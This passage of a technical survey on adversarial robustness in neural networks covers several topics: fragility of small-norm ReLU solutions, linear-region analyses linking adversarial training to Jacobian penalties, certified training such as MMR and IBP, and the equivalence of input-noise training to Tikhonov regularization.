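- **A** has one unit per input, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2\,t_j-1)$.
- **B** has one unit per input without a bias, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1\,t_j)$.
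- **C** has one unit per class, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1\sum_j t_j)$, with the sum over that class's 50 coordinates.

The sign of each unit's output weight matches its label. The squared norms in the table include the biases and use the scaling of each unit that minimizes the norm.

| Network | Squared weight norm | Unitwise $\ell_2$ bound per unit of $\varepsilon$ | Lipschitz constant | Smallest $\ell_2$ attack that reaches the boundary |
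|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 204 | 20 | 2 | 5.0 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 1 | 1.4 |
| C | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.0 |

Network A is the most robust, yet it has the largest weights, the largest unitwise bound and the largest Lipschitz constant. At the first input, network B's units for the other inputs have a pre-activation of exactly zero, so any increase turns them on. An attack that raises each of the last 50 coordinates by 0.2 moves the input a distance of only 1.41. Each of the 50 units then lowers the output by 0.02, which cancels the original output of 1. The same attack doesn't change the output of network A, because biases of $-1$ keep those units off. These biases account for much of A's weight norm. A reaches its Lipschitz constant of 2 only where all its units are on at once, far from any training input.

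Vardi and colleagues prove that the same weakness appears at every stationary point. The first-order conditions make each unit's weight vector a combination of the training inputs that activate it. Units with positive output weights point towards the positive inputs and away from the negative ones, and the opposite holds for units with negative output weights. Moving a positive example along $-\sum_i y_i x_i$ therefore lowers the pre-activation of every positive unit and raises that of every negative unit. Near-orthogonality ensures that the cross terms don't reverse this. Some negative units may be off at first, but the same conditions limit how far below zero their pre-activations can be, so a small first part of the move turns them on. The rest of the move lowers the output through all the negative units.

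This also explains the size of the attack. Each training example contributes to the change in output, so the step needed along each input shrinks as $1/m$. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the combined length of $m$ such steps is proportional to $\sqrt m$ times the length of one step, which gives $\sqrt{d/m}$. The direction depends only on the training data. The same perturbation, up to sign, works on every example and every network that training might reach, whatever the network's width.

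Experiments suggest that the limit on $m$ comes more from the proof method than from the phenomenon itself. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions and with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples. Perturbations along a single direction, much smaller than $\sqrt d$, changed the predictions on all examples at or near the smallest margin. Those examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units had almost no effect.

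### Clustered data and unseen examples

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the fragility theorem from random training points to data that form $k$ clusters, and to new examples from the same distribution. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, each cluster has a single label, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ is added to every coordinate. The training set must contain at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, which makes it very likely to include some from every cluster.

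Under these conditions, the network at every stationary point classifies almost all new examples correctly, even if it has far more parameters than training examples. Yet a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the network's prediction on almost all of these examples, again assuming that each label has a fixed share of the clusters. A network with one unit per cluster and negative biases, like network A, withstands perturbations of up to $\sqrt d/8$. The small-norm solution thus avoids overfitting, the usual goal of regularization, but is less robust than it could be.

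The theorem is asymptotic, and its conditions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. In a million dimensions with exactly orthogonal centres, they allow fewer than two clusters when $\sigma=1$ and about 1,777 when $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$. But the theorem covers networks that learn their own features, unlike results that rely on the kernel approximation for infinitely wide networks.

Adversarial training would favor the robust network in these theorems over the small-norm one, provided the training radius is between the size of the attack that defeats the small-norm network and the size that the robust network withstands. At such a radius, as all the weights and biases grow at suitable rates, the worst-case logistic loss of the robust network goes to zero, while that of the small-norm network goes to infinity. Adversarial training and vanishing weight decay therefore have different minimizers on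 such data. The theorems don't establish whether gradient-based adversarial training would find the robust network.

### The activation function changes what a small norm favours

Frei and colleagues proved that trained networks are fragile but did not identify the function these networks learn. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose that this function resembles network C. In their setting, the data has $K$ subclasses with orthogonal centres of length 1, and each class consists of several subclasses. They conjecture that ReLU units trained from very small initial weights learn the average direction of each class. They prove that a classifier built from these averages fails under $\ell_2$ attacks slightly larger than $1/\sqrt K$.

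Their remedy is a different activation, in which a unit with weights $w$ outputs

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|_2^{p-1}}.$$

The ordinary ReLU is the case $p=1$. A larger $p$ weakens a unit's response to inputs that point in a different direction from $w$. For a weight vector of length 1, a pre-activation of 0.1 produces an output of 0.1 with $p=1$ but only 0.001 with $p=3$. Like the negative biases in network A, a larger exponent keeps many slight activations from adding up to a large change. With $p\ge2$ and one unit per subclass, the classifier withstands attacks of almost $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$, however many subclasses there are.

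For $p\ge3$, Min and Vidal conjecture that training finds this robust classifier. Their partial proof covers early training, when the weights are still tiny and mainly change direction, and uses a simplified training set of only the subclass centres. With $p=1$, every input that activates a unit pulls on it equally, which draws the unit towards the class average. With $p\ge3$, inputs closer to the unit in direction pull harder, so a unit that starts away from the average gets no closer to it and can settle on a single subclass.

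A comparison of weight norms supports the same conclusion. Suppose a class has six subclasses and the network must output 1 at each centre. When a unit is scaled to minimise its weight decay penalty, that penalty is proportional to $|v|\,\|w\|_2$. This product is $6^{p/2}$ for one unit along the average direction and totals 6 for six separate units. For $p=1$, the single unit has the smaller penalty (2.4 compared with 6). The penalties are equal at $p=2$, and at $p=3$ the separate units have the smaller total (6 compared with 14.7). Weight decay therefore favours the fragile solution with the $p=1$ activation and the robust solution with the $p=3$ activation. This compares only two candidates, so it doesn't prove that either has the smallest possible norm.

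In simulations with ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions, trained networks came close to the class-average classifier for $p=1$ and to the subclass classifier for $p=3$. Min and Vidal also trained networks to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits, with each digit as a subclass. Larger values of $p$ made the networks more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and slightly more accurate on clean images. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain this. Min and Vidal suspect that the improvement comes from the more varied hidden features they observed at larger $p$.

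## Piecewise-linear networks: equivalence inside one linear region

The convex program of Bai and colleagues could use the linear formula for two-layer networks because its constraints kept every unit from switching on or off within the attack radius. The same reasoning applies to ReLU networks of any depth. As long as no unit switches, the network is affine (linear plus a constant), and the worst-case loss has the same closed form as for a linear model. In a trained network, however, some unit may switch under a perturbation much smaller than the attack radius.

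### Regions and their local weights

For a given input $x$, write a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. This list is the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Let $\Phi_x^\ell$ be the diagonal matrix that holds the zeros and ones of layer $\ell$, and $W^\ell$ the weight matrix of that layer. Applying the ReLU is then the same as multiplying by $\Phi_x^\ell$, so the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, is

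$$J(x)=W^L\,\Phi_x^{L-1}\,W^{L-1}\cdots\Phi_x^1\,W^1.$$

When $x$ and $x+\delta$ lie in the same linear region, $f(x+\delta)=f(x)+J(x)\,\delta$ exactly. Every hidden unit's pre-activation is also affine in that region, so the region is a polytope with at most one facet per hidden unit.

With two classes and a single score $f$, the Jacobian is a single row $v(x)$. If the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ lies in one region, then

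$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(y f(x+\delta)\big)=\phi\big(y f(x)-\varepsilon\|v(x)\|_*\big).$$

This is the linear identity with a local weight vector in place of $w$. The local weights differ from region to region, so each training example may have its own norm term. The ball may also fit inside the linear region for some examples but not others, and this can change at every training step. The two objectives are therefore equal only for some parameter values.

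### A one-dimensional failure

The network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has three regions.

| Region | Units on | Slope | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x<0$ | none | 0 | 0 |
| $0<x<1$ | first | 1 | $x$ |
| $x>1$ | both | −2 | $3-2x$ |

At $x=0.9$ the score is 0.9 and the slope is 1. Extrapolating this slope puts the nearest sign change at $x=0$, a distance of 0.9. But the nearest region boundary is 0.1 away, at $x=1$. Beyond it the score falls, reaching zero at $x=1.5$, which is 0.6 from $x=0.9$.

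For $\varepsilon=0.7$, the regional formula gives a smallest possible score of $0.9-0.7=0.2$, so the point appears safe. The true minimum is $-0.2$, at $x=1.6$. With label $+1$, the worst-case hinge loss is 1.2, but the formula gives 0.8. The formula also gives the wrong attack direction. Because the slope at $x=0.9$ is positive, PGD started there moves left and misses the successful attack to the right.

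### PGD as a power method

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, study networks with several outputs, called logits, one for each class. They replace the dual norm with an operator norm of the Jacobian,

$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q,$$

the largest change in the logits, in $\ell_q$ norm, per unit of $\ell_p$ perturbation. For $p=q=2$ this is the largest singular value, or spectral norm. Their theorem states that adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing this norm under the following conditions:

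- The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each training input lies in one linear region.
- The attack is PGD with a step size that tends to infinity. Each step then lands on the surface of the ball, in a direction that depends only on the latest gradient.
- The attack maximizes the $\ell_q$ distance between the logits of the clean and perturbed inputs.
- Both $p$ and $q$ are 1, 2 or $\infty$.

The first condition makes the change in the logits equal to $J\delta$. For $p=q=2$, the gradient of its length points along $J^\top J\delta$, so each step replaces $\delta$ with a vector of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This is the power method, a standard way to find the largest singular value of a matrix. Suppose $J$ stretches the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and the attack starts in the direction $(1,1)$. After one step the direction is $(9,1)$, and after two it is $(81,1)$.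 The attack converges to the direction that $J$ stretches most, which gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q\Big]=\mathbb E\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}\big].$$

The left-hand side is already a clean loss plus a penalty. Standard adversarial training maximizes the classification loss itself, so the theorem does not cover it even when every ball lies in one region. For example, if a network's two logits are $10x+1$ and $10x$, an attack moves both by the same amount and changes neither the cross-entropy nor the predicted label. The spectral norm is still $10\sqrt2\approx14.1$, and training with the penalty would tend to reduce it.

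For some pairs of norms, including $\ell_\infty$ attacks with $q=2$, computing the operator norm is NP-hard, and the iteration can stop before it reaches the maximum. Take the three logits $x_1+x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack that starts in the direction $(1,-1)$ stays there and moves the logits by $\sqrt2$ per unit of radius, while the direction $(1,1)$ would move them by $\sqrt6$. In such cases the theorem shows that the two algorithms take the same steps, but both can miss the maximum.

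### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Roth and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a WideResNet. The experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions. The attacks maximized cross-entropy and took ten steps, each a fifth of the radius. The training radii were 1.75 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and nothing ensured that balls of that size stayed within one linear region. The step size seems to matter least, because robustness levelled off with larger steps and barely changed even when they were very large.

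They tuned each penalty so that clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training. For the smaller network and $\ell_2$ attacks, clean accuracy was 83.6% with adversarial training, 84.6% with the spectral-norm penalty on the Jacobian, and 93.5% with standard training. The adversarially trained and penalized networks were equally robust to PGD across a range of attack sizes, and the WideResNets gave the same result. Both methods also strongly reduced the Jacobian's singular values at test images.

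A global penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices lowered clean accuracy to 81.5% but had almost no effect on the singular values and added little robustness. A penalty on $J(x)$ acts at the training points, but Roth and colleagues expect the global penalty to act mainly in empty parts of the input space, such as the steep transitions between classes.

The match between adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty is less surprising once one sees how they computed the penalty. They describe a direct version, which penalizes the squared singular value, and a second version,

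$$\frac\lambda2\,\big\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $v$ is the direction found by the power method. They found the second slightly more stable, and they list a radius among the penalty's settings, which only the second version needs. The penalized training thus appears to have searched for a harmful direction and then evaluated the network at a perturbed input, at the same radius as adversarial training. It also took as much computation. The experiment supports a close link between two kinds of search, but it is weaker evidence that a penalty computed only at the clean input would do as well.

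### Do attacks stay within one region?

In their 2020 reviews of the paper, two reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected to the theorem's first condition. One suspected that it fails at realistic radii such as 8/255, and the other pointed out that it would have to hold throughout training. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) had already given reason for doubt in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, where they found the linear regions of normally trained networks too small to yield any meaningful guarantee.

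Roth and colleagues accepted that exact equivalence needs the condition, but replied that the correspondence holds approximately over a much larger area, as long as the Jacobian hardly changes. To test this, they measured how far the last hidden layer's output departs from its linear extrapolation as the input moves away from $x$. The departure stayed small up to the training radius, even in adversarial directions, for networks trained adversarially or with the Jacobian penalty, but it was much larger for a normally trained network. Only about 3% of activations changed under adversarial perturbations within that radius, and about 1% under random ones.

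In a network with 10,000 units, 3% is still 300 switches, so the ball spans many regions. The network can still be nearly linear across the ball if the switches change the slope only slightly. If a network has a switching point every 0.01 and each switch changes the slope by 0.001, the slope changes by only 0.1 over a distance of 1. In the one-dimensional example, a single switch reverses the slope. The quality of the approximation depends on how much the Jacobian changes across the ball, which the number of regions does not reliably indicate.

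The reply is convincing about trained networks, and the first reviewer accepted it, but it is less convincing on the objection about the whole of training. Adversarial training produces this linearity, which standard networks lack. Early in training, the Jacobian may still vary widely within the ball, and the penalty at the clean input can then differ greatly from the worst-case loss. The second reviewer asked for the same measurements during training, but the paper reports them only for trained networks. Roth and colleagues leave open the problem of proving a theorem that allows units to switch, because the effect of each switch depends on the particular weights and activation pattern.

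### Pushing region boundaries away from the data

Training can also encourage the ball to fit inside one region. Croce and colleagues do this with a penalty on two distances. Within the region of $x$, hidden unit $j$ has a pre-activation $V_j\cdot z+a_j$ at input $z$. The distance from $x$ to the nearest region boundary is

$$d_B(x)=\min_j\frac{|V_j\cdot x+a_j|}{\|V_j\|_*}.$$

The second distance is how far away the prediction would change if the region's affine function continued for ever. If $v_s$ is the row of the Jacobian for class $s$, it is

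$$d_D(x)=\min_{s\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_s(x)}{\|v_y-v_s\|_*},$$

which is negative for a misclassified point. For a correctly classified point, no perturbation smaller than both distances can change the label, so the smaller of the two is a certified radius. If $d_D\le d_B$, then $d_D$ is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

In the one-dimensional example, $d_B=0.1$ and $d_D=0.9$ at $x=0.9$. The certified radius is 0.1, which is correct but far below the true radius of 0.6. At $x=1.4$, $d_B=0.4$ and $d_D=0.1$, and the certified radius of 0.1 is exact.

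The penalty, called the maximum margin regularizer or MMR, is

$$\mathrm{MMR}(x)=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big)+\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big),$$

with target distances $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$. If both targets are 0.5, the penalty at $x=0.9$ is 0.8, and all of it comes from the region boundary. In practice, Croce and colleagues average over several of the nearest boundaries so that each training step moves more of them. Computing the penalty takes no search over perturbed inputs. The first term is a soft form of the constraint in Bai and colleagues' convex program.

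The table gives results for convolutional networks under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, as percentages of test images. The true robust error lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean error | Error found by attacks | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.82 | 3.0 | 100 |
| | MMR | 1.65 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| | Both | 1.19 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
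| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 11.54 | 21.5 | 73.0 |
| | MMR | 14.52 | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| | Both | 14.50 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 27.04 | 52.5 | 88.5 |
| | MMR | 34.61 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| | Both | 35.38 | 47.9 | 54.2 |

The abstract claims an improvement over adversarial training in both bounds. The improvement in the upper bound is large. But on MNIST, FashionMNIST and a dataset of German traffic signs, attacks on these networks found fewer errors after adversarial training alone than after either version of MMR.

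An experiment that trained networks without the region term also suggests that the term makes robustness easier to prove but does not clearly increase it. On MNIST with one hidden layer, the average $\ell_2$ perturbation that an attack needed to change the label was 1.69 with or without the term, but the provable lower bound fell from 0.69 to 0.35 without it. On FashionMNIST, the attack needed larger perturbations against the network trained without the term (1.30 compared with 0.85).

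One reason is that exact verifiers, which use mixed-integer programming, slow down with every unit that might switch within the ball. Verification on 1,000 MNIST images took almost 2,000 minutes for a normally trained network and certified almost none of them. For networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that all the networks it examined from several other robust training methods also had a significant fraction of stable units, which provably never switch within the ball.

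For a fully connected network with one hidden layer, the linear formula gave the exact distance to the decision boundary for more than 99% of traffic-sign test images and about 11% of FashionMNIST test images. For convolutional networks, it was exact for less than 0.1% of test images on every dataset tested. The exact distances for the traffic-sign test images also allowed a check of the widely used Carlini-Wagner attack. For 18.5% of those test images, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% larger than necessary.

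### Guarantees in several norms

A network trained to resist attacks in one norm may have no guarantee in another. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) extends the penalty by applying both of its terms in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms at once. Because the network is locally linear, this gives guarantees for every $\ell_p$ norm in between.

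Suppose a classifier is safe against $\ell_1$ perturbations up to 1 and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations up to 0.1, on images with 784 pixels. For an arbitrary classifier, these two facts guarantee safety only up to an $\ell_2$ radius of about 0.105. An affine classifier divides the space into half-spaces, and any half-space that contains both balls also contains every line segment between them. The largest $\ell_2$ ball that these segments cover has radius $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.316$, whatever the number of pixels. The same argument applies to a ReLU network if both balls lie in one region, because regions are convex.

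Croce and Hein tested the method against an attacker who may choose any of the three norms. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2 for $\ell_1$, 0.1 for $\ell_2$ and 2/255 for $\ell_\infty$, the penalized network had a certified upper bound of 64.6% on its error under attack. A network adversarially trained against all three norms had no guarantee (an upper bound of 100%). As with a single norm, the penalized network had the better guarantee but was less accurate. Under the attacks tested, it misclassified 63.8% of images, compared with 57.1% for the adversarially trained network. Without an attack, the error rates were 47.0% and 35.4%.

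### Certified training since then

Later certified training has largely relied on bounds that remain valid when units switch. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. In the one-dimensional example at $x=0.9$, with a radius $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.1, the first unit outputs at least $0.9-\varepsilon$ and the second at most $\varepsilon-0.1$. The score is therefore at least

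$$(0.9-\varepsilon)-3(\varepsilon-0.1)=1.2-4\varepsilon,$$

which is positive for radii below 0.3. IBP certifies three times the radius that the region boundary allows, though still only half the true one. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, which no single input produces.

Training on IBP bounds alone minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD supplies a lower bound. Recent methods combine the two. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the method MTL-IBP minimizes

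$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. SABR computes interval bounds only over a small region that an attack selects, and TAPS trains the first part of the network with IBP and the second with adversarial training. Interval bounds also underlie all four methods that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares on CIFAR-10. An alternative is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. One such design, SortNet, does particularly well on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 but is less competitive at smaller radii. The search for perturbed inputs that a penalty was supposed to replace is thus part of several leading methods for certified training.

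### How regions move during training

Adversarial training changes the linear regions mainly near the data. Roth and colleagues counted how many units keep their state when the input changes. By this measure, both adversarial training and their penalty enlarged the regions around test images but had no effect around inputs drawn uniformly at random.

Regions near the data can also grow late in prolonged training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) tracks local complexity, the density of region boundaries around a point. It finds that boundaries can accumulate around the training data during an ascent phase, then move away from both training and test points during a later phase called "region migration". Robustness that appears long after the network has fitted its training data coincides with this later phase. This does not show that larger regions cause the robustness, since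 the network's slopes around the data may shrink at the same time.

Theory does not yet fully explain these observations. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) calls the dynamics of linear regions a significant open challenge even for shallow networks. In the kernel regime, where networks such as extremely wide ones behave like kernel machines, the regions barely change during training, so results for these networks cannot explain the migration.

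Measurements of region size are not all comparable either. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures migration by the distance between each layer's representation of an input and the surfaces where that layer's units switch. Unlike $d_B$, this distance is not a safe radius for the input, because earlier layers can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the representation.

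## Training with input noise as Tikhonov regularization

Nonlinear networks are easier to analyse if random noise replaces the adversary, because an average over perturbations is easier to calculate than a maximum. Training with input noise adds a new random vector to each input every time it is used. For smooth networks and small noise, this is approximately the same as training on clean data with a penalty on the squared gradient of the network's output. This penalty is a form of Tikhonov regularization, which penalizes the squared size of a function or of its derivatives. The result is almost two decades older than adversarial training, but it applies to random perturbations, which do far less damage than adversarial ones of the same size.

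### The small-noise expansion

Let $r=f(x)-y$ be the residual and $\xi$ Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, starts from a second-order expansion of the network,

$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\nabla f\cdot\xi+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\xi,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. To second order in the noise, the squared error $(f(x+\xi)-y)^2$ is then

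$$r^2+2r\,\nabla f\cdot\xi+(\nabla f\cdot\xi)^2+r\,\xi^\top H\xi.$$

The term $2r\,\nabla f\cdot\xi$ averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. The coordinates of the noise are independent, so $(\nabla f\cdot\xi)^2$ averages to $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2$, and $r\,\xi^\top H\xi$ averages to $\sigma^2r\,\Delta f$. Here $\Delta f$ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate. The result is

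$$\mathbb E_\xi\big(f(x+\xi)-y\big)^2=r^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2+\sigma^2r\,\Delta f+O(\sigma^4).$$

Bishop's printed formula has only half of the Laplacian term, but this error does not affect his argument because he later drops the term.

For a linear model, the Laplacian and all higher terms are zero, so the average noisy loss is exactly $r^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$, the ridge regression loss. The squared error under attack also contained a cross term between the residual and the size of the weights. That term is absent here because random noise is as likely to move the prediction toward the target as away from it.

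For a nonlinear model, the Laplacian term can be negative. If the prediction at $x$ is too high, a function that curves downwards around $x$ has a lower average there, which reduces the noisy loss. Bishop notes that the combined penalty has no lower bound, which makes it unsuitable for direct minimization.

### When the Laplacian term is negligible

Bishop's argument for dropping the Laplacian term assumes plentiful data and a network flexible enough to represent the best prediction, which for squared error is the average target at each input. Small noise moves the best prediction away from this average by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Individual residuals can remain large at the minimum, but their average over the targets at a given input is also of order $\sigma^2$, so the Laplacian term is of order $\sigma^4$.

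This shows that the term is small at the minimum, but removing it can still move the minimum. Suppose the target is exactly $x^2$ and the inputs are spread evenly over a long interval. Away from the ends, the noisy loss is minimized by $x^2+\sigma^2$, while the clean loss plus $\sigma^2$ times the squared gradient is minimized by $x^2+2\sigma^2$. The penalty therefore shifts the solution twice as far as the noise does. Restoring the Laplacian term gives the correct $x^2+\sigma^2$. Bishop's statement that the same function minimizes both objectives is therefore true only in the limit of vanishing noise, where both minimizers become $x^2$.

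The approximation is more useful for a network that can fit its training data in many ways. The Laplacian term vanishes for every function that fits the data exactly, as *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) points out. Among these functions, training with small noise then favours those with the smallest gradients at the training points, much as adversarially trained linear regression favours the smallest weights that fit the data.

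An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, more cautiously described the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those used in regularization. He also found that weak noise on the network's output changes the objective only by a constant, so it cannot improve generalization. With squared error, for example, independent output noise of variance $s^2$ adds $s^2$ to the average loss whatever the weights are. In An's simulations, input noise improved generalization on both a regression and a classification problem, while noise on the weights helped only with classification.

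### An exact identity

No expansion is needed to separate the effects of noise. Let $\bar f(x)=\mathbb E_\xi f(x+\xi)$ be the function averaged over the noise. Then

$$\mathbb E_\xi\big(f(x+\xi)-y\big)^2=\big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_\xi\,f(x+\xi).$$

This is the usual decomposition of mean squared error into squared bias and variance. It holds for noise of any size and for any function, smooth or not, whose output has finite variance under the noise.

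For small noise and smooth $f$, the averaged function $\bar f$ is about $f+\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta f$, and the variance is about $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2$. The Laplacian term thus comes from the bias and the gradient penalty from the variance. *Noise Injection* relates the averaging to the heat kernel. If $f$ were a temperature, $\bar f$ would be the temperature after heat had spread for a time proportional to $\sigma^2$, which blurs the sharp features of $f$.

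The expansion uses only the derivatives of $f$ at $x$, so it does not account for how $f$ behaves farther away. For $f(x)=\sin(\omega x)$ at $x=0$ with target 0, the gradient formula gives a noisy loss of $\omega^2\sigma^2$, while the exact value is $\tfrac12(1-e^{-2\omega^2\sigma^2})$. At $\omega\sigma=0.1$ these are 0.0100 and 0.0099, but at $\omega\sigma=1$ they are 1 and 0.43. As $\omega\sigma$ increases further, the penalty grows without limit while the exact loss stays below 0.5. For the formula to be reliable, $\sigma$ must therefore be small compared with the distance over which the slope of $f$ changes substantially.

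### What happens at kinks

The ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. At $x=0$ with target 0, the noise switches the unit on half the time, and the exact noisy loss is

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\xi)^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Squared bias accounts for $0.16\sigma^2$ of this and variance for $0.34\sigma^2$. The gradient formula gives 0 with the left derivative and $\sigma^2$ with the right derivative. Reducing the noise doesn't help, because the error shrinks only as fast as the loss.

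With a different target, the error can be larger than the penalty. If the target is 1 and $\sigma=0.1$, the clean loss is 1 and the gradient formula gives a noisy loss of 1 or 1.01, but the exact noisy loss is 0.925. The noise raises the average output by about 0.04, closer to the target, which lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$.

Few training points lie exactly on a kink, but a kink also affects the noisy loss at nearby points. For a point one standard deviation to the left of the kink, with target 0, the noisy loss is $0.075\sigma^2$, while the gradient formula gives zero. At two standard deviations, the loss is only $0.006\sigma^2$. In a ReLU network, all the curvature is at the kinks, so the Laplacian is zero at almost every training point. Yet with densely spread data, a share of the points proportional to $\sigma$ lies close enough to a kink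 for the noise to carry them across it, and each can change the loss by an amount proportional to $\sigma$. Their combined effect on the average loss is of order $\sigma^2$, the same as the gradient penalty.

Another approach is to smooth the activation function rather than differentiate it. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) does this for two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are multiplied by Gaussian noise. It approximates the average loss as the sum of the loss of a network with a smoothed ReLU and a term that resembles a ridge penalty, and bounds the error. For a fixed input, the smoothed activation matched simulations up to a noise level of about 0.2.

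### Models with fixed features

Noise does become an exact weight penalty when the trained part of a nonlinear model is linear. Let $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where the features $\phi$ are fixed and training adjusts only $w$, as in a kernel machine. The identity gives

$$\mathbb E_\xi\big(w\cdot\phi(x+\xi)-y\big)^2=\big(w\cdot\bar\phi(x)-y\big)^2+w^\top C(x)\,w,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the noise-averaged feature vector and $C(x)$ is the covariance of the features under the noise. The average of $C(x)$ over the training inputs depends on neither $w$ nor the targets. With unlimited noise samples, the objective is therefore exactly that of a ridge regression on smoothed features, with a penalty that weights some directions more than others. The noise need not be small.

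Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, work out the performance of such a model when the features come from a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. They consider Gaussian inputs and let the number of examples, input coordinates and features grow in proportion. As the number of noisy copies per example also grows, the training and test errors approach those of a ridge regression with a modified activation function and the penalty

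$$\tfrac12\,w^\top\big(\hat\mu_1^2F^\top F+\mu_3^2I\big)w.$$

The matrix $F$ holds the first-layer weights, and the two constants depend on the activation function and the noise level. Individual training inputs no longer appear in the penalty.

This equivalence is asymptotic and rests on a conjecture that the nonlinear features behave like correlated Gaussian variables. Dhifallah and Lu support the conjecture with simulations but do not prove it in general. In one simulation, with noise as large as the inputs and 180 noisy copies per example, the model trained with noise and the ridge regression performed almost identically.

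Fixed features also allow a deterministic penalty to replace noise in practice. In *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022) predict a chaotic system with reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks in which training adjusts only the output weights. These models feed their predictions back in as inputs, so small errors can grow. The penalty approximates the average effect of many small noise samples by linearizing the network's response to them. Training with either noise or this penalty gave long-term predictions that appeared to stay stable indefinitely, while models without regularization were unstable. The penalty was faster to tune than noise. These results concern stability to a model's own small errors rather than to an attacker's perturbations.

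### Noise in every layer

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extend the expansion to deep networks with noise in every layer except the last. For half the squared error, the average loss rises by

$$\frac12\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\mathbb E\|J_k(x)\|_F^2+\text{remainder},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise variance in layer $k$ and $J_k$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to that layer's activations. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the root of the summed squares of a matrix's entries. Layer 0 is the input, so its term is Bishop's penalty. Each layer's own derivative also enters the Jacobians of all earlier layers, and the penalty therefore acts most strongly near the output.

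The equivalence is approximate and assumes smooth functions. The remainder involves higher derivatives of the network and higher powers of the noise, but with input noise alone it also contains Bishop's Laplacian term, which is of the same order in $\sigma$ as the penalty. Whether the remainder matters is therefore partly an empirical question. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, the penalty was larger than the remainder for every batch tested before training, and it remained larger on average over the first 100 training steps. Networks trained with the penalty and networks trained with noise also had similar test losses throughout training. These results are good evidence that the penalty captures much of the effect of the noise, although a penalty that is merely larger than the remainder meets only a weak standard for equivalence.

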